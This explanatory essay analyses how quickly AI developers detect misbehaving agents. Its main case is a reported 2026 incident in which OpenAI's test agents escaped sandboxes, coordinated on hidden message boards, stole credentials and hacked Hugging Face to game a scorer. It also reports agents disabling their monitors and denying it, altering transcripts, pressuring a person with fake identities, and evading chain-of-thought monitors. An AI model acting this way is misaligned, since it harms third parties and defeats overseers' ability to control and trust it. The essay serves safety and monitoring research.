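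Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. On July 19, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its systems, which staff traced to ExploitGym. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

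### Counting the days

The length of the delay depends on which event starts the clock.

| Starting point | Days to the July 19 alert | Days to the link on July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| An internal team sees unusual agent activity (around May 26) | 54 | 55 |
| A security alert fails to stop the run (June 27) | 22 | 23 |
| Agents reach the internet again (July 8) | 11 | 12 |
| The Hugging Face intrusion begins (July 11) | 8 | 9 |

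OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until July 20, a detection latency of nine days. Its monitoring did not shorten the attack, which Hugging Face had ended a week earlier, after about two and a half days. The July 19 alert concerned OpenAI's own network.

That alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. This was faster than the five days in the lender example, but during those hours the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, took control of one of the machines underneath their sandboxes, and created a new administrator account. Staff deleted the account about eight hours after the agents created it.

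Stopping every copy took longer. OpenAI had reported that all workloads using the main model's family were shut down by July 23, but it then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29.

A correct alarm at the start of the intrusion could have prevented most of the damage to Hugging Face. If an alert had come at 04:38 on July 11 and staff had taken the same five and a half hours to respond, they would have begun stopping the runs at about 10:12. The agents would already have had some of Hugging Face's credentials, which they shared on their message board at 05:04, but they did not run their first command on its servers until 16:07.

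Stopping the run on June 27 would not necessarily have prevented the attack, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs launched on July 7 or later. OpenAI would also have had to delay new runs until it understood why the old ones had gone wrong.

### Scale, speed and motive

Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 joined the attack.

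Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the group and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of July 13, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files, or nearly ten a minute. A person reading one every ten seconds without a break would need eight days to finish, which is longer than the whole episode lasted.

The attack also grew faster than any single agent could have managed. Early on July 11, an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and a second agent repeated it and shared the method on the board. Hundreds of others then stopped what they were doing and helped. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. The damage rate therefore rose steeply after the first success, so a detection delay of a few hours allowed far more damage on the afternoon of July 11 than it would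 have on July 9.

The agents wanted a passing score. The 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the codes that prove success, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. METR understands that OpenAI never built such a check, in which case the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

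### Reuters's account and OpenAI's objection

Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, published before OpenAI's technical report, drew on people familiar with the investigation. Two of them said OpenAI realised its own agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement on July 16. Over the weekend of July 18 and 19, staff spotted clues in internal logs. By the time OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about it, Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the FBI. Reuters concluded that at least a week had passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's realisation.

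A spokeswoman for OpenAI said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were. OpenAI's later report partly supports the objection. Reuters described a single agent and dated its attempts to break out to around July 9, while the report describes many agents that were on the internet on July 8. But the report supports the story's main claim about timing, and it is worse for OpenAI in one respect, because it dates the first signs that staff noticed to late May.

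California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company missed or ignored warnings for six weeks before the attack. That roughly matches the 46 days from May 26 to July 11. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI ignored the warnings or failed to understand them. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

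### Incidents found months later

Hugging Face's announcement gave OpenAI a reason to look for a connection. Other incidents came with no such clue and took longer to find. In July, Anthropic discovered that its models had entered three organisations' systems two to four months earlier, during tests dating back to April. It found these cases by reviewing 141,006 recorded sessions.

An auditor who read a random sample of those sessions would probably have missed all three cases. If each case appeared in only one session, reading 1,000 sessions would have given the auditor about a 2% chance of finding any of them, and an even chance would have required reading about 29,000. An attack on another company is also much easier to recognise than a slightly oversized loan.

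Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported a fourth case on September 10. It was the oldest of the four, dating from January, and the last to come to light. Anthropic found it in August, six to eight months after it happened.

The Australian case took nearly as long as the April ones. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. The access was discovered in August and publicly reported on September 10, 84 days after it happened. California's complaint against OpenAI also alleges that the company's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

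Outsiders sometimes find an incident first. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the research group Transluce found signs that AI agents had tried on May 28 and June 9 to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada. Transluce told the Canadian government on September 28, 123 days after the first attempt. The attempts apparently failed. Transluce could not confidently link them to OpenAI, although they resembled activity it had recently attributed to the company's agents.

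Some delays matter less than their length suggests. On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic disclosed this 83 days later, but the tip had been marked as spam and never reached investigators.

Detecting an incident may not end it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a test in which it asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. The model created fake identities and used them to pressure a real person into approving malware for a code repository. Anthropic's review found that the model was very hard to turn away from the attack, even after it was told that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. An overseer who relies on telling an agent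 to stop may therefore respond slowly even after a correct alarm. Cutting off the agent's access does not require its cooperation.

Meta said on August 6 that one of its models had accessed the internet on its own and hacked another company (SHOOTonline, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). The attack itself is undated, so the case can't be used to estimate detection latency.

### Where the time went

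Missing data explains little of the delay in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had the messages and the agents' written reasoning, and it says the reasoning monitors it has since extended to research runs would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Missing data may matter more in future cases. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents from October. In one, an agent switched off alerts to OpenAI's security team. In the other, an agent removed its own monitor and then denied doing so.

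Unread records were a larger problem. Anthropic's sessions had existed for months before anyone searched them for break-ins. Four sources told Reuters that OpenAI's tests ran so fast and produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up. METR and Redwood later examined about 1,300 very long transcripts, leaving much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The work used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

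OpenAI missed its best chances to act because staff misread two alerts, on June 27 and July 5, which came 14 and six days before the intrusion. Staff investigated both promptly and found real problems. After the first, they underestimated how serious the behaviour was. After the second, they repaired the store and restarted the tests.

Slow escalation made these mistakes more likely. If the people who handled the July 5 alert had known what their colleagues saw in May, they might have recognised a pattern of agents working together to escape their sandboxes and kept the tests switched off. OpenAI now says that alignment, safety and security teams need a shared procedure for such cases, with clear authority to stop a run.

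Some of the evidence was also split between two companies. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI had records of those agents. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, neither company appears to have realised that the agents were the same. Comparing credentials and addresses revealed the connection on July 20, and might have done so three days earlier.

Under OpenAI's new, tighter limits, its system for monitoring agents' reasoning is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If on-call teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. This rule would have changed the outcome on June 27, because responders had confirmed that the scanning was real and came from the agents. It would have helped less on July 5, when staff stopped the activity but restarted it without knowing what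 else needed fixing.

The rule also makes false alarms more disruptive, since each one that staff cannot dismiss within 30 minutes interrupts a test. A hacking test could trigger many alerts about ordinary hacking. OpenAI plans to escalate only particular kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. In a test where agents should never reach the internet or communicate with each other, either event would be strong evidence on its own, and staff could act without first collecting days of results.

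### The cases missing from the table

The known delays understate delays in general because they exclude incidents that nobody has found yet. A June incident that takes a year to discover will not appear until the following summer, and by mid-November the longest delay a June incident could show was about five months. The months-long delays at Anthropic are a reason to expect more cases from 2026 to emerge later.

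Developers also know of incidents that have no public timeline. According to the Californian complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 incidents. If the 27 are among the 80, about two in three remain undisclosed. IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. In September, the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that leading AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Some may prove trivial, but with so many to review, a serious case could wait a long time before anyone examines it.

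The incidents also provide little evidence of how long a schemer could stay hidden. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task score, and METR found that when they discussed altering records of their actions, they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people. Network scanning by agents in the earlier runs triggered the June 27 alert, and their heavy traffic crashed the package store a week later. An agent with a long-term reason to hide from its overseers could have avoided both the scanning and the heavy traffic.

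## When does detection come too late?

Hugging Face could replace the credentials stolen in the July attack. But according to OpenAI, the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories and passed some private data through public ones, and deleting the public copies would not reveal who had already read them.

The loan agent could do harm that is just as varied:

| What the agent does | How the lender undoes it | What an extra month's delay adds |
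|---|---|---|
| Lowers the minimum income in the approval rules | Changes the setting back | A month of loans made under the wrong rule |
| Makes a bad loan | Collects or sells the debt, at an average loss of $500 | A month of further bad loans |
| Emails the customer file, with incomes and bank details, to a stranger | It can't | Nothing, if the stranger has already read the file |

The environmental economist Anthony Fisher has defended distinctions like these since the 1970s. In *Reflections on Irreversibility*, Fisher (2000) recalls that some critics at the time said everything is irreversible because time doesn't run backwards, while others said nothing is because enough money can restore or replace whatever is lost. He answers with the example of a dam. Removing it leaves sediment and unstable banks behind, and people who value an untouched canyon may not accept a restored one. Burning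 a coal deposit to generate the same electricity is just as permanent, but it matters less because other deposits can replace it.

By this test, a leaked password is a fairly minor loss if the lender replaces it before anyone uses it. A customer can also open a new bank account, with some trouble, but can't change their income history.

### The chance of one bad step

Suppose the fault that makes the agent misread payslips also makes it misread email addresses, so that each day it has a 1% chance of sending the customer file to a stranger. The lender discovers the fault only through defaults. The chance that the file has leaked by the end of an exposure window of W days is

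1 − 0.99^W

| Exposure window | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| 105 days | 65% |
| 5 days | 4.9% |
| 1 day | 1% |

With steady damage, each day the lender cut from the window saved the same $10,000. With a leak, cutting a day helps more when the window is already short. Cutting five days from a six-day window lowers the chance of a leak from 5.9% to 1%, while cutting five days from a 105-day window lowers it by less than two percentage points, because the leak has probably happened already. Better statistics therefore do little for a lender that relies on defaults, since it would still face a 62% chance of a leak even if it needed no time to gather evidence.

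Running more copies of the agent raises the risk quickly. If ten copies each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the file each day, the chance that at least one leaks it within five days is almost 40%.

### An agent that chooses its moment

The 1% figure applies to an accident that is equally likely on any day. A schemer's chance of leaking the file might be zero for two years, until the first day that a leak suits its aims. If sending the file takes a minute, a one-day window doesn't protect the lender once the schemer decides to act.

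The lender should therefore compare its exposure window with the agent's fastest route to an irreversible result. An agent that already has the file and an open internet connection needs only one step. If it first has to obtain a password and then get past the network controls, it might need days, and the lender could notice the attempt at each stage.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face posted the company's credentials on their shared message board 26 minutes after first extracting confidential data from its servers. OpenAI's new rules allow an hour to respond, so a response that met them could still have come too late to stop the sharing. The agents had spent days preparing, which gave staff time to notice them earlier, but a schemer that hid its preparations would give less warning.

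Making the agent take longer to do harm can be as useful as detecting its deception sooner. If the lender keeps the customer file on a system that notifies staff and makes the agent wait a day for access, the lender gains a day to stop the agent.

### Keeping a way back

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to build this concern into the agent itself. They usually model the world as a set of states, with actions that move the agent from one state to another with some probability. Many exploration methods assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this assumption is false for most physical systems. A robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't recover on its own.

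They propose a weaker requirement. The agent has a home state, and its operator may recall it. A plan is δ-safe if, when the operator recalls the agent, there is a return plan that would bring it home with probability at least δ. For the lender, home could mean that the customer file exists only on the lender's own servers. A careless agent with a 1% daily chance of leaking the file would meet a δ of 95% if the lender recalled it within five days, but not if the lender waited six.

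Moldovan and Abbeel also show why a list of forbidden actions isn't enough. In one of their examples, a safe plan and an unsafe plan use the same action in the same state, and the difference lies in how often the agent visits that state. Similarly, one loan to a factory worker is harmless, but a thousand loans to workers at the same factory could ruin the lender. It also isn't enough for the agent to know that a way back exists, because setting out is unsafe if it can't tell which of two paths is the return route.

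Checking whether any δ-safe plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It keeps the guarantee but may rule out some safe exploration. They tested it on grids of up to 50 by 100 squares and on Martian terrain, both far simpler than the software systems in an office. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers a similar guarantee with less computation, by starting from actions known to be safe and expanding cautiously. A lender could likewise start its agent on small loans and add powers one at a time.

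These guarantees hold only if the beliefs behind them are accurate, so they can't be relied on if the agent supplies those beliefs. A schemer could report that a backup exists when it doesn't. It might also refuse to carry out the return plan, whereas the helicopter follows its plan because its controller has no other aim. The lender's staff would have to confirm for themselves that the return plan works and be able to carry it out without the agent's help.

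Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimate an action's degree of reversibility from experience. They define this as the highest probability, under any later plan, of returning to the state before the action. A version with a time limit counts only returns within K steps. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes around a warehouse, one push against a wall takes at least 17 moves to undo, so it is irreversible if K is 10 but not if K is 20.

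One method for estimating reversibility learns from the order of events. If a plate is always intact first and broken later, the change is probably hard to reverse. A neural network predicts which of two moments from the agent's past came first, and its confidence is converted into a reversibility score. This score is provably at least half the true probability that the agent, behaving as it currently does, will return to the earlier state. A score of 0.05 therefore means that it returns at most 10% of the time. The method can flag a dangerous action this way, but a high score doesn't guarantee that an action is safe.

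In one test, an agent had to get to the other side of a lawn that turned brown wherever it stepped. The researchers trained a network on random movements and blocked every action the network scored below 0.2. The agent learned to reach its goal without once stepping on the grass, but it learned more slowly than an unrestricted agent.

A deceptive agent could corrupt this score by shaping the records used to compute it. If the loan agent kept marking loans as defaulted and then as repaid, default would look easy to reverse. It could also email the customer file and delete the sent message, leaving the mailbox looking as it did before. Untampered records have gaps too, because the network can compare only states that have occurred in the same run, and a lender that has never had a leak has no examples of one. Grinsztajn and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could use the method to seek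 irreversible effects.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method's short time window and its single threshold for every situation, and adds an explicit rollback step. The lender could use rollback to restore a changed setting, but not to retract a file that a stranger has already read.

### What waiting is worth

An overseer who is unsure about an irreversible step can also wait. Economists call the benefit of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to separate work by Henry in the same year.

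Suppose the agent recommends sending the customer file to an outside firm that offers better fraud checks. The lender thinks there is a 90% chance that the firm is secure, which would gain the lender $50,000, and a 10% chance that the file leaks, which would cost the lender $400,000. Sending the file today looks worthwhile, since its expected value is 0.9 × $50,000 − 0.1 × $400,000 = $5,000.

The lender could instead spend a month inspecting the firm before sending the file. If the inspection always shows whether the firm is secure, the lender sends the file only to a secure firm. The month's delay reduces the gain to $45,000, so this plan is worth 0.9 × $45,000, or $40,500, before the cost of the inspection. If the lender learns nothing from the inspection about whether the firm is secure, sending the file a month late is worth only $500, which is $4,500 less than sending it immediately.

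The agent might write a favourable inspection report whatever the firm was like, and then the lender would learn nothing from it. The same problem affects decisions about the agent's own authority. Waiting another year before letting it move cash helps if a harmful agent would reveal itself in that time. A careless agent probably would, but a schemer that lends well until it has access to the cash would not.

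Caution can also cause permanent losses. Fisher notes that greenhouse gases persist for centuries, but that money spent on equipment to reduce emissions is also hard to recover if warming turns out to be mild. Similarly, an applicant the lender turns away while it waits can borrow elsewhere and never come back. Fisher concludes that irreversibility changes the balance of costs and benefits but doesn't rule an action out.

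### Effects that outlast the agent

Some harm persists after developers remove what made it possible. OpenAI's rebuild of its package store in early July removed the agents' first message board. But some of the agents OpenAI tested afterward ran on a model trained while that board existed, and on July 8 they built a new one. They wrote their messages in folder names instead of the text files earlier agents had used.

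OpenAI later found that in rare cases agents had learned to use improvised channels during training, and that training had reinforced the habit. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI says this experience "likely" made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model. That inference is reasonable but unproven, because agents had invented the first board in May, when the store held no earlier one to learn from. The July agents might have done the same without the training.

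A learned habit is stored in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and any model developed from those weights may inherit it. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it. It also moved the saved versions of their weights into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protect them.

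Developers can usually undo a habit by returning to a version of the agent saved before the habit appeared and training again. The longer detection takes, the more training they have to redo. If a habit began three months before anyone noticed, they may have to discard three months of training, and they first have to work out when it began.

Locking the weights does not remove files that the agents leave behind. On July 19, agents running on a different model, with different later training, found a signing key and code for forging login tokens that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store. They used them to make themselves administrators. The next day, responders removed 22 model-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. The lender could make a similar mistake by retiring a bad agent and then training its replacement on the old one's approvals.

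### Small steps and repeated corrections

Christiano gives a formal bound on the damage a system can do before retraining, but he doesn't think that small individual stakes make a situation safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of days. If people there couldn't understand what AI systems were doing, the systems could still do great harm through many small changes.

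Suppose a lender has 50 loan officers, and each month it replaces one of them by giving more work to an AI agent. It could reverse any single month's decision by hiring someone. After four years, only two officers are left, and the agent writes the credit memos, maintains the default records and drafts the reports that managers use to judge it. The lender may no longer have anyone who could tell whether those reports are true.

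Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* is more hopeful about trial and error. The essay compares safeguards to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would train a model and check it in several largely independent ways, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release. Anthropic expects this process to produce a well-aligned model after a fairly small number of attempts, but is not certain that it will.

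The plan depends on detecting misalignment before the model does unrecoverable harm. Anthropic thinks about six good methods would be enough for early systems with roughly human-level skills. If each method independently caught 85% of misaligned models, all six would miss about one in 88,000. Developers could then test a thousand misaligned models with about a 1% chance of letting any through. If each method caught 60%, the six would miss about one in 244, and at least one of the thousand would almost certainly get through.

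The methods may not fail independently, though. A model that has learned to keep signs of deception out of its written reasoning could get past every check that relies on that reasoning. Anthropic also warns that each round of testing and retraining favours models that can evade the tests, and that the plan may stop working once models are much better than people at reasoning about safety.

The Hugging Face attack supports part of Anthropic's premise because, according to OpenAI, a known kind of monitor would have caught the agents in time. But OpenAI was not running that monitor on those tests, and a method that can detect misalignment helps only if someone uses it before the irreversible step.

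Anthropic's approach also partly answers Christiano, because a check that finds misalignment in the model doesn't require anyone to understand each small step the model takes. But the checks have to stay out of the agent's reach, since more rounds of testing may not help if agents can alter the tests that developers use to correct them. In July, one OpenAI agent replaced a trusted software image, used in a security test, with its own version, though OpenAI found no evidence that any test ran the altered image.

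### What a late alarm still achieves

A lender that discovers the leak three months later can still warn its customers, who can watch for fraud and change their account numbers. Repairs can also help outsiders. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the package store's software, about the flaws its agents had found and helped it check the fixes.

Knowing who caused the harm also matters, because an organisation that blames an outside hacker may leave its own agent running. An investigation can improve later training too. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often models break into off-limits infrastructure. In early experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its original level when the models ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding product. This is useful evidence about agents that chase a score, but weak evidence about a schemer, which would have strong reason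 to follow such instructions during a test.

Deterrence is probably the weakest benefit of late detection. California's lawsuit gives developers a reason to watch their agents more closely, but a later penalty can affect an agent only through further training, which, as Byrnes argues, may teach it to hide its behavior better. The threat of a penalty also won't deter a schemer that has already achieved its aim.

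### Asking first

The lender can require approval before the agent takes a step that nobody can undo. The rule might cover sending customer data outside the company, deleting the only copy of a record and paying money into a new account. OpenAI has a version of this in Codex, its coding product, where a second model reviews any command that needs extra permissions and either blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI tested this reviewer on recorded runs from the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

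Catching most dangerous requests may not be enough against a persistent agent. If a reviewer catches 90% of them and the agent can keep trying, 20 independent attempts give it an 88% chance of getting at least one through. If the first refusal suspends the agent, that chance falls to 10%, so a refusal should be treated as an alarm.

Approval takes people's time. If the agent makes 40 such requests a day and each takes five minutes to check, a reviewer paid $60 an hour costs the lender $200 a day. If a leak costs $400,000 and the reviewer would stop every leak, the review is worth paying for when the daily chance of a leak is above 0.05%. The careless agent's chance is 1%, far above that. But ten copies of the agent would need 33 hours of review a day, and a request made in the evening may have to wait until morning.

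The lender could reduce the workload by letting software decide which actions a person needs to review. Grinsztajn and colleagues point out that a threshold that is too lenient lets irreversible actions through, while one that is too strict may prevent the agent from learning its task. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to judge whether an agent's current state is already irreversible. That is useful for a robot that a person can pick up and reset, but a check meant to prevent a file leak has to come before the action.

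The agent should not decide which of its own actions count as irreversible. The reviewer also needs to see the actual file and destination, since a summary written by the agent could describe the customer file as a routine report. A reviewer who approves requests one at a time still won't notice the slow loss of the 50 loan officers, because each month's request looks harmless. To catch that loss, the lender would have to review everything the agent had taken over in the past year and check that the remaining staff could still do the lending without the agent.

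## Does watching the process catch harm sooner?

Asking a person to approve each risky step is a small-scale form of process monitoring. The lender could extend this to ordinary loans by having a person or another AI model check each one soon after the agent acts, reading the agent's actions, its tool calls and their results, and its chain of thought.

All of this material exists on the day of the approval, so detection latency no longer includes the 90-day wait for the outcome. It includes only the time it takes to come across a bad loan and recognise it.

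The harder part of monitoring the process is recognising the agent's harmful method, or at least seeing that something is odd. An outcome monitor doesn't have to understand how the agent does harm, because defaults cost money whatever caused them.

### Five days instead of a hundred

Suppose the lender's staff review a random 5% of approvals, or ten loans a day. A tenth of the agent's loans are bad, so the reviewers see about one bad loan a day. If they recognise 20% of the bad loans they review, they catch the first one after five days on average, compared with about 100 days for outcome monitoring. The damage before detection falls from about $1.0 million to $50,000. The chance of waiting more than 15 days is about 5%.

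The reviewers will also flag some honest approvals by mistake. If they flag 2% of them, the nine honest loans they read each day will produce an average of 0.18 false alarms and the one bad loan will produce 0.2 correct ones, so nearly half of all alarms will be false.

| Share of reviewed bad loans recognised | Average time to first catch | Damage before first catch | Share of alarms that are false |
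|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 days | $50,000 | 47% |
| 5% | 20 days | $200,000 | 78% |
| 1% | 100 days | $1.0 million | 95% |

Process monitoring is faster than waiting for defaults until recognition falls to 1%, when the two are equally slow. Its alarms stop being informative earlier, at 2%, because below that an honest loan is more likely to trigger an alarm than a bad one.

This comparison favors process monitoring, however. The outcome monitor raised one false alarm every 1,000 days, whereas these reviewers would raise one every five days even if the agent were honest. The estimate of five days to detection therefore assumes that somebody can check whether each alarm is correct, for instance by phoning the applicant's employer. If such checks are inconclusive, the lender can only watch whether alarms become more frequent, and a harmful agent raises their rate from 0.2 to 0.38 a day. A CUSUM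 monitor with one false alarm every 1,000 days would need roughly 50 days to detect that increase, which is half the time outcome monitoring takes but ten times the first estimate.

The checks also have to be cheap. An honest agent would set off 73 false alarms a year. Suspending the agent each time, at $20,000 per suspension, would cost the lender $1.46 million, while making a few phone calls to check the loan, at $200 per alarm, would cost $14,600. The lender should therefore check the flagged loan first and suspend the agent only if the loan turns out to be bad.

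### Tricks the monitor never recognises

The calculation above gave every bad loan the same 20% chance of being recognised, so the reviewers were bound to catch one eventually. A 20% recognition rate could also arise if there were five ways to disguise a bad loan and the reviewers always recognised one of them and never the other four. If the agent picked one disguise at random and kept using it, there would be a 20% chance that the reviewers caught the agent within about a day and an 80% chance that they never did.

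In the second case, the lender has to wait for defaults. The average damage before detection is about $802,000, compared with $50,000 in the first case, even though the reviewers recognise 20% of tricks in both. Reading every loan instead of 5% would barely help.

A deceptive agent is more likely to put the lender in this position than a faulty one. An agent that misreads payslips makes errors regardless of what reviewers can spot, whereas training can favour whichever disguise gets past them. The lender can plant bad loans of known kinds among the files to measure how often its reviewers recognise them, but it can't test them on disguises that nobody has thought of, so it should keep counting defaults as well. Defaults would also reveal honest mistakes in which every step looks sound, such as lending to workers whose employer is failing.

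### What the written reasoning adds

Developers have tried to measure how much a monitor gains from reading an agent's reasoning. OpenAI's study *Monitoring Monitorability* scored monitors by multiplying the share of bad cases they flagged by the share of good cases they cleared. A monitor that guessed at random would score 0.25, because it would get half of each right.

The researchers used GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, as the monitor. Its performance was middling with only an agent's tool calls and final answers, significantly better with only the chain of thought, and better still with everything. Longer reasoning also tended to be easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a summary of the work, describes most leading reasoning models as "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so".

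These scores do not convert directly into days saved. The lender's reviewers would score 0.2 × 0.98, or 0.196, which is worse than guessing. Yet more than half of their alarms are correct, compared with only a tenth for random guessing. The score weights the two rates equally, but a low false-alarm rate matters a great deal when harm is rare and every alarm takes time to check.

Monitoring an agent's reasoning also works only as long as that reasoning remains informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, recommends investing in this kind of monitoring but warns that it may be fragile. The paper also asks developers to consider how their decisions affect their ability to monitor reasoning.

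Training that penalises suspicious reasoning threatens this kind of monitoring. If the lender deducted reward whenever the agent's reasoning mentioned padding a loan, the agent could avoid the penalty by either stopping the padding or not mentioning it. Both would reduce alarms, but the agent would keep the reward for the first instalment only if it continued padding loans without mentioning it. Models in the research Rogero reviewed came to disguise their reasoning in this way and continued cheating.

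A developer can apply this pressure without meaning to. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. After investigating, it concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected how well monitors could read them. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

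### GPT-6 Astra is harder to read

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called the model its most capable broad release and acknowledged that it was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. OpenAI tests this kind of control by telling models to reason in a particular way, such as only in lowercase letters. Following that instruction is harmless, but a model that can do so may also be able to leave out whatever a monitor is looking for.

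In published tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes another result from the model's system card, the safety document published with it. In one test, just telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it shorten that reasoning disproportionately.

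Monitors with the full context, which could read everything the model produced, also did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and a model that can hide on request won't necessarily hide on its own. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside innocent-looking text. The company infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which would fit the earlier finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor.

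OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. But the same drop would appear if Astra behaved no better and the monitor caught half as large a share of its misbehaviour as of Sol's. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so at least part of the improvement may be real, but the number of flags can't establish how much.

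Monitoring Astra's actions may work better than monitoring its reasoning. Forkast reports that, according to the system card, monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, points out that an agent still has to act to affect the world, and argues that monitors that see only actions can by default catch most of the most destructive ones.

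That argument works better for some harms than for others. Emailing the customer file to a stranger looks wrong regardless of the agent's reasoning. But approving a bad loan is the same action as approving a good one, and the only difference may be why the agent chose that applicant. So the lender would lose more than most if it could no longer read the agent's reasoning.

### Replaying the Hugging Face attack

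In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in recordings of the July attack. The company also says its current reasoning monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in and more than ten days before staff connected the agents to it.

The replay had the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitor better at catching the types of behaviour involved. It is unclear how much of the one-day warning depends on those improvements. A fairer test would use a monitor finished before the incident.

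A recording also cannot show what the agents would have done if the reviewer had stopped them. They had spent days looking for ways around obstacles and might have found another route. But blocking one early step could have prevented hundreds of later ones, so counting flagged actions may understate the benefit. OpenAI's post also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters in a hacking test because much of the permitted work looks dangerous.

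The clearest lesson is that monitoring can't catch harm in activity it doesn't cover. Before July, OpenAI monitored reasoning in many of its training runs and in most of its internal use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the attack. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For models in Astra's class, the rule covers all tool use. The lender would make the same mistake if it reviewed new loans carefully but never looked at refinancing.

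### When agents alter the record

The monitor also needs accurate records. METR and Redwood examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had altered the record of their own tool calls in about 7% of them, so the transcript could show one command when the system had run another. At least a fifth of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts in some way.

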